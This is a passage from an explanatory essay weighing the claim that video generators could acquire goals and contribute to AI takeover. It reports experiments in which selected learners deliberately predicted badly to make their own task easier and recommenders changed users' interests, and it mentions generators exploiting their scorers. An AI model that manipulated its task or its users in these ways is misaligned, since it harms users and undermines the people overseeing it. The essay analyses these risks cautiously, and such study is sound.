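The usual sampling procedure makes this less likely. It draws a clip that seems likely given the prompt, without comparing how accurate different clips would be once people had seen them. Most prompts also describe invented scenes, so no later recording could show whether the clip was accurate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest further safeguards, such as asking a predictor only about the past, or about a world where nobody sees its forecast. However, a world in which people ignore a powerful predictor is odd, so the second safeguard may produce forecasts based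 on an equally odd explanation for why they ignore it.

### An experiment with self-influencing prediction

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training teaches a learner to make its own task easier. In their simplest experiment, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number is exactly 0 in the next round.

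If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error from 1 to 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to 1.25. The learner can therefore do better in the long run by deliberately predicting the first number badly.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments, didn't use their predictions to make the task easier. Their updates used only the first term of the formula for dL/dθ, although the second term wasn't zero here. The result often changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This method selects learners by how well they perform after their predictions have changed the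 task, so it can favour those that made it easier.

In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of their environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Developers of video generators could introduce a similar kind of selection by releasing several versions and keeping the one that viewers use most. Choosing one version out of eight supplies only three bits of selection, because it halves the possibilities three times. That is very little if it happens once a year, but it would add up if the selection ran automatically every day and each version built on the last.

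The experiment is good evidence that a change in the training procedure can reward influence over the world without any change in the loss, but because the learners depicted no characters, it provides no evidence that a character's goal can come to steer the generator. A goal learned in this way would concern predictability or popularity, as would the goal of a generator that turns its camera to the wall. A generator could therefore acquire a goal of its own in either way, but that goal would not come from a character.

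### When a machine carries out the behaviour

A depicted agent can affect the world even if its goal never steers the generator. If a robot copies the movements in a clip of someone smashing a vase, it will smash a real vase. The generator may have no goal, and with another prompt it would show someone dusting the vase instead.

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about predictors that depict other AI systems, since a model that accurately predicts a dangerous AI can produce dangerous output just by predicting. For a video generator, the prompt might be "an advanced robot alone in a house". Training clips may include films in which advanced robots attack their owners, and the generator could reproduce that behaviour. A program that made a real robot copy it would cause harm. To prevent this, developers could change the prompt or the training footage, or have the program check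 movements before carrying them out.

A character can also have effects outside the clip, because viewers may act on what it does. For example, viewers may send money when a depicted presenter asks for it. But if the presenter makes the same appeal whether or not anyone ever pays, the generator isn't producing the appeal in order to get money.

People might also move the machinery into another model. One commenter on *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* worried less about running Sora in a loop than about someone finding the layers that do the simulation and building them into a new model. That model could be trained on another task and wouldn't have to produce video. Simple-WAM, which acts on a video network's activations, is a partial example. People supply its goal, so the machinery can serve a new purpose without developing a goal of its own.

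### No reported case

Two searches of research preprints in late 2026 found no report of an image or video generator that chose its outputs for effects beyond the picture or clip. The searches were narrow, so they may have missed one. One search returned *CoRe*, in which a generator learned to exploit its scorer, but the score depended only on the generated video.

The evidence supports some parts of the takeover claim much better than others. The form of the denoising loss is a mathematical fact, and experiments show that generators can exploit scorers and that selection can favour learners that influence their own task. Only arguments support the steps specific to a takeover. No experiment has shown a video generator redirecting the machinery it uses for its characters towards a goal outside the clip, or choosing what to generate based on such a goal.
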